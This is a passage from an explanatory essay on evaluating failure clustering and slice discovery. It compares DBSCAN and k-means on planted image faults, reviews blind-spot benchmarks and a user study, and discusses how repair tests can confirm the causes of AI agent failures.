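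DBSCAN had a large advantage because it formed many more clusters. The top pipeline formed 174 clusters and captured 28 causes, about six clusters per cause, while k-means formed 19 and captured 17. Small clusters are more likely to be pure, and more clusters mean more chances to capture a cause. K-means might also have found more of the rare causes with 174 clusters, as it did in the artificial data once *k* reached four, but the elbow rule kept the number low. The HDBSCAN pipeline in the table didn't use UMAP, so it can't be compared cleanly with DBSCAN either. The researchers dropped two other algorithms after a trial on one network because of their low silhouette scores, which may have ruled out a method that finds long clusters well.

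Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters little added work because an engineer can watch a cluster's images as a short animation. Six clusters of agent trajectories would take much longer to read.

They then tested causes they had not planted, using the three networks whose simulator settings they knew. For example, if an eye was looking almost exactly along the border between two gaze directions, they assumed that this made it hard to classify. The VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN pipeline captured all of these causes, with a purity of 87%. K-means with the same image model reached a purity of 85% to 87% but captured only about half of the causes. One HDBSCAN pipeline had a purity of 90% and a coverage of 34%.

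The rule for capturing a cause was looser here, since a cluster counted for whichever cause was most common in it. Each cluster could still capture only one cause, so five clusters could capture at most five of the nine causes listed for the gaze network. Some of k-means's low coverage may again come from the small number of clusters.

### From blurred images to agent runs

A planted visual fault such as blur is visible in the image itself. Blur changes every pixel in much the same way, whatever the picture shows, so almost any embedding will reflect it. By contrast, the cause of an agent's failure may leave no trace in the text, as in run 3 of the unsaved reports, and one cause can produce very different text, as with the misread file and payment errors. A run may also contain several errors, whereas each altered image has only one planted fault.

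Attaoui and colleagues also count a cause behind 10% of the images as rare, but the largest group that ProbeAgent found held only 15 of 1,244 failures, about 1.2%. Their poor coverage of causes below 5% may therefore be the result most relevant to agents. Although the experiment is good evidence that DBSCAN with UMAP can recover visible faults, it only weakly supports the claim that this combination would work best on descriptions of agents' errors.

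On agent data, AutoTraceGT recovered roughly three quarters or more of the failure modes on human-written lists, but such lists record what people believed the causes were. A test with known causes would start from tasks that an agent normally completes, then remove the instruction to save from some runs, cut others short, and replace a tool's error message in others. Each fault should appear in several kinds of task, because otherwise a method that groups runs by topic could appear to have found the causes. Tian and colleagues' malfunctioning tools already supply failures with known hazards.

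Even on images, results may not carry over from one kind of planted fault to another. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, the benchmark on which InfEmbed did well. It uses simple drawings in which the researchers control every feature, and a network has to report whether a drawing contains a square. They create a blind spot, such as squares that appear with circles, by mislabeling the training images in that group. They then check that the network fails on the blind spot and almost nowhere else.

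A group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blind spot. A method discovers a blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots that a method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no blind spot. Because groups are combined, a method isn't penalized for splitting a blind spot into several groups. Each method may return only ten groups, so it can't get a perfect score by making every image its own group.

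Plumb and colleagues also planted blind spots in networks trained on photographs, where they lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot, which the same paper introduced, fits a Gaussian mixture to a two-dimensional projection of the images and the network's confidence. Every method did much worse on photographs than on drawings, and Spotlight fell from second place to third. On both kinds of image, methods generally found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined ones. Much of the failure on drawings came from merging several blind spots into one group. A benchmark that plants one fault per model, such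 as Domino's, can therefore overstate how well a method would work on a model with many faults.

Planted causes are a less complete test in a realistic system, such as a network that classifies photographs, because the system also has natural blind spots. A group that matches nothing planted could be either a mistake or a discovery, so Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate. They also acknowledge that blind spots created with wrong labels may differ from natural ones.

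### What people conclude from a group

Planted causes can't show whether the clusters in a new set of real failures match real causes, so someone usually looks at each cluster's members and names what they share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the conclusions people reach this way are true.

The researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and looked at its failures on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked errors at random each produced 20 groups of images. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced each group. For each group, they described a type of image on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

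The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and found enough to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

| Source of the group | Images that fit the description (of 20) | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
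| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups were about equally coherent, judging by the number of images that fitted a description, and both had significantly more fitting images than groups of random errors. Domino's groups led to correct hypotheses more often than PlaneSpot's, and only Domino's did so significantly more often than the random groups. Within the groups from these two methods, coherence didn't predict correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

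People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and their descriptions all matched for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and all differed for 30%. Attaoui and colleagues are more optimistic, citing their earlier user study in which five images per cluster were enough to identify the cause. The faults in their driving images may have been easier to recognise.

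Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent groups mislead because slice discovery methods pick out errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would show a perfectly coherent group on which the network is always wrong, and a person would conclude that the network can't classify such photographs.

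Clustering only failed runs can't show whether a feature they share makes failure more likely. Suppose a cluster contains 30 failures, and in every one the agent was reading a spreadsheet with merged cells. If the agent handled 300 such spreadsheets and failed on 30, its failure rate was 10%. If it also fails on 10% of other spreadsheets, merged cells make no difference. To check this, the evaluator has to find the successful runs with merged cells too.

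A language model can help with that search. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, which turns a suspected pattern into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a collection. In the paper's example, a developer suspects that a classifier wrongly marks comments about Muslims as toxic. A keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss relevant comments that use neither word. With the fuller set of comments from SemSlicer, the developer can compare error rates instead of relying on the few mistakes that raised the suspicion.

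A hypothesis that is correct in Johnson and colleagues' sense may still not identify a cause. The network may do badly on images of broccoli on pizza because the pieces are small, because melted cheese covers them, or because it has learned to associate broccoli with other vegetables nearby. Separating these explanations requires changing one factor at a time.

### Repairing the supposed cause

An evaluator can test the supposed cause of a cluster by fixing it and checking whether the failures stop. If they do, the result supports the explanation, because the failures could have continued. ProbeAgent's recurrence tests instead recreate a suspected trigger to see whether the error returns.

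CE-Graph tests repairs automatically. A language model proposes five edits for the largest cluster, and the system tries each on ten of the cluster's failures and keeps the best. In one example, about 30% of a workflow's failures on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fell into a cluster of wrongly factorised quadratic equations. Telling the model to double-check its factorisation resolved 85% of those failures.

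Clustering also seems to have helped. Without it, CE-Graph's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 51.3% on MATH and from 94.3% to 91.5% on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Removing the step that tests each edit lowered accuracy more, to 49.1% and 89.8%. These results suggest that the clusters were useful targets for repairs, but not that each cluster had a single cause, because one edit, such as advice to double-check, could prevent several kinds of error.

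Choosing the best of several repairs also exaggerates how well it works. If each of five edits really fixes half of a cluster and each is tested on ten sampled failures, the highest-scoring edit will fix 6.8 of them on average. Testing that edit on a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate.

A convincing repair test needs two comparisons. The first reruns the cluster's failures without the repair, because agents often fail a task on one attempt and pass on the next. The second applies the repair to failures outside the cluster. Suppose 20 of a cluster's 40 failures pass when rerun without the repair, and 34 pass with it. If the repair raises passes among 40 failures outside the cluster only from 20 to 21, it is specific to the cluster, which supports the explanation. If it raises them from 20 to 33, the repair is a general improvement, and its success is little evidence of why the cluster's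 failures belong together.

In their earlier paper, Attaoui and colleagues picked unlabelled images that resembled those in the clusters, had engineers label them, and trained the car networks on them. Accuracy improved by up to 35%. This is a practical success, but extra training on difficult images could help even if some clusters mixed several causes.

### Judging clusters by their use

The tests can disagree. For example, k-means with four clusters gets perfect purity but a poor adjusted Rand index on the artificial data. In *Clustering* (2012), von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that there is no general way to settle such disagreements, because clustering is not a mathematical problem independent of its application, and the quality of a clustering depends on what it will be used for. They propose a taxonomy of clustering problems, with evaluation methods suited to each use, instead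 of a search for the best algorithm.

How closely failure clusters need to match causes depends on how they will be used. Someone choosing which runs to read needs high coverage but can tolerate a cause being split across six clusters. Someone estimating how often each failure mode occurs has to merge those clusters first and account for the noise points. An engineer looking for a repair may accept two causes in one cluster if the same change fixes both.

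But a cluster can lead to a working fix even when its explanation is wrong. Suppose an evaluator finds a cluster of runs that ended before the agent saved its report. Most of them ended because, as in run 3, the software stops a run at the first message without a tool call, but the evaluator concludes that the agent no longer had the instruction to save in its context. The team has the software send a reminder whenever a run ends without a file. The failures stop because the reminder restarts the run, which any message would have done. Later the team switches to a model with a much longer context window and removes the reminder, thinking it is no longer needed. The failures return because the software still ends runs early.

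Von Luxburg and colleagues could reply that predicting the effect of later changes is also a use, and that the cluster's explanation failed at it. That is fair, but an evaluator who wants to make such predictions has to test the cause, even after a successful repair. A simple test here would be for the software to restart the run with the single word "continue", which doesn't repeat the instruction. If the agent then saves the report, it had not lost the instruction.
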